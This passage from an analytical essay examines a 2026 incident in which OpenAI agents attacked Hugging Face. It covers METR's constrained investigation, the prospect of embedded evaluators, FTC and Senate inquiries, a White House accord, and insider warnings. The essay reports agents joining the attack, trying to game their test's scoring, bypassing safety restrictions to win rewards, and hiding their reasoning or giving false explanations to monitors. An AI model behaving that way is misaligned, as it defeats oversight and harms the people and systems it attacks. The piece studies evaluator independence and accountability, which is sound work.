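- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could describe the terms and tell readers if something important was missing.
- METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. OpenAI had first said that they were trying to get the answers. METR also found that no agent had tried to warn a human and that at most six had briefly considered it.

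OpenAI controlled the evidence, but METR could check whether it was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of individual agents' work. METR sampled 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in the records. When METR wrote in a draft that it could be missing important events, OpenAI checked for itself, found that the records covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and supplied many more. METR repeated the test with a new sample and traced 99 of 100 messages to agents in the larger set of records.

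The episode suggests that an evaluator can gain some power from the right to publish its doubts. OpenAI wanted an independent report, which would have been much less useful to it if the evaluator had written that most of the evidence was missing.

METR still had reasons to be gentle. It states in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. METR is funded by donations, so OpenAI couldn't threaten its income, but METR needed access to the evidence for this incident and will need it for future ones.

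METR also had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the analysis, because the records were far too long for three people to read. That model had taken part in the attack. METR checked samples by hand but acknowledges that it would have struggled to notice if the model's analysis was misleading.

The limits on the investigation's scope mattered more than the redactions for judging whether OpenAI had ignored known problems. The investigation excluded the agents' behaviour in May, the break-ins on OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and how well the company had investigated and fixed the problems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and that confirming its claims was not their role. The public therefore knows a great deal about what the agents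 wrote to one another but relies mostly on OpenAI's account of what managers knew and when.

METR had asked for a broader investigation the day before it agreed to these terms. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

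### Would embedded evaluators be more independent?

In September Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Evaluators who work inside a company for months could notice a problem while it is happening, and would rely less on evidence the company had selected. If one had been at OpenAI in May, she might have heard about the agents' messages from the team that found them.

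But she would probably depend on the company more than METR did in August. She would need its permission to come to work each day and make friends there, and a quarrel over one finding could cost her access to everything else. A confidentiality agreement could also leave her knowing much more but no freer to share it. Employees might avoid her, too, after OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact in October.

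The contract could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing access for a fixed term, letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, and allowing the evaluator to report a serious danger to a regulator without the company's approval. A similar change worked in Gujarat, where auditors became far more honest once plants stopped choosing and paying them. Without such terms, embedding is likely to make evaluators better informed but more dependent on the company, and the public would benefit only from what the company lets them say.

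### The official inquiries and the White House accord

On September 30 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can open investigations on its own initiative, demand documents and sue. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it, though it may have given investigators more to ask about.

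The Senate inquiry was more directly connected to the disclosure. In early September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Some other members of Congress had asked the company about further incidents, and Koch, Turner and Scorah cite a complaint that it was "refusing to tell" them. California's investigation got more information from the company, but the state asked later, when more was already public.

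The White House preferred a voluntary arrangement. On September 29, Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Among other things, the companies agreed to maintain internal controls and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

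The incidents probably helped bring about the accord, since the signing came after a summer of escapes and four days after the disclosure about government websites. The accord gives outsiders another public promise to hold the companies to. But a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings.

### The November warning from insiders

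On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of them thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A middle option was to keep the strongest models for internal use.

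The employees' main technical worries were that more capable models were getting better at cheating to win rewards during training, even when that meant bypassing safety restrictions, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* adds that they thought executives had become "out of touch" with the risks.

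Much of this was already public. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described similar warnings and resignations in February. By late July more than 1,200 staff at AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development, a total that later reached 1,386. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, publicly agreed with him.

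The November report added accounts of doubts about particular unreleased models at both companies. Some of its sources wanted to stop training, whereas the July letter had only asked for the ability to slow down later. But the sources were anonymous, an understandable precaution less than two months after OpenAI's dismissals, and the report included no document or test result that a regulator or court could use.

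The companies answered by pointing to steps they had already taken. OpenAI mentioned safety requirements it had published six days earlier, which might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it could hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that Anthropic also cited its delay in training a recent model. Neither company announced that it would stop releasing models.

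Lawmakers responded within about a day. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted the employees to tell the public directly what they knew and urged his party to prioritize oversight of AI companies. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. As members of the minority party, they could do little more than object. The report may have its main effect after control of the House changes in January, if its sources are willing to testify.

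Amodei's new proposal for federal regulation came six days after the report. The report may have encouraged him, but the reaction to Anthropic's leaked bill and the political changes of November explain the proposal at least as well.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics think AI companies benefit from frightening people. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", by which he meant that it wanted rules that would burden its smaller rivals. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of catastrophe are another form of hype, because they make the technology seem more powerful than it is.

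These critics can point to some of the companies' own statements and actions. OpenAI's statement on the Hugging Face attack described its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to them. Altman said OpenAI had helped write the July letter on slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, so the letter was not simply a protest by employees against their bosses.

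Hugging Face also drew a lesson that suited its business, which includes hosting freely downloadable models. It said in its announcement that commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack, so it had used a freely downloadable model on its own machines, and it advised others to keep one ready. The advice may still be good, and the attack still happened. Hugging Face's records matched OpenAI's, which is much better evidence about the attack than either company's motives.

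The charge of hype is less convincing against the employees who spoke to Axios. They accused their own executives of underestimating the danger, which seems unlikely to help sell a model. Many probably own shares and would lose money if the price fell. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the morning the report appeared, though other news could have caused that. Coxon resigned before he gave his warning, and denied that it was "a marketing stunt".

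Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the fears as a distraction but said labs would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe. Nvidia earns money when AI companies train more models, so his dismissal deserves as much suspicion as those companies' warnings.

People can sincerely believe a warning that also benefits them. What a company gives up is better evidence of its concern than what it says, so OpenAI's decision to shelve a release is stronger evidence than its description of the July attack as a "warning shot". But a company might also delay a model because it works badly or because releasing it would invite lawsuits. An evaluator who could publish the test results without the company's permission would help outsiders tell these reasons apart.
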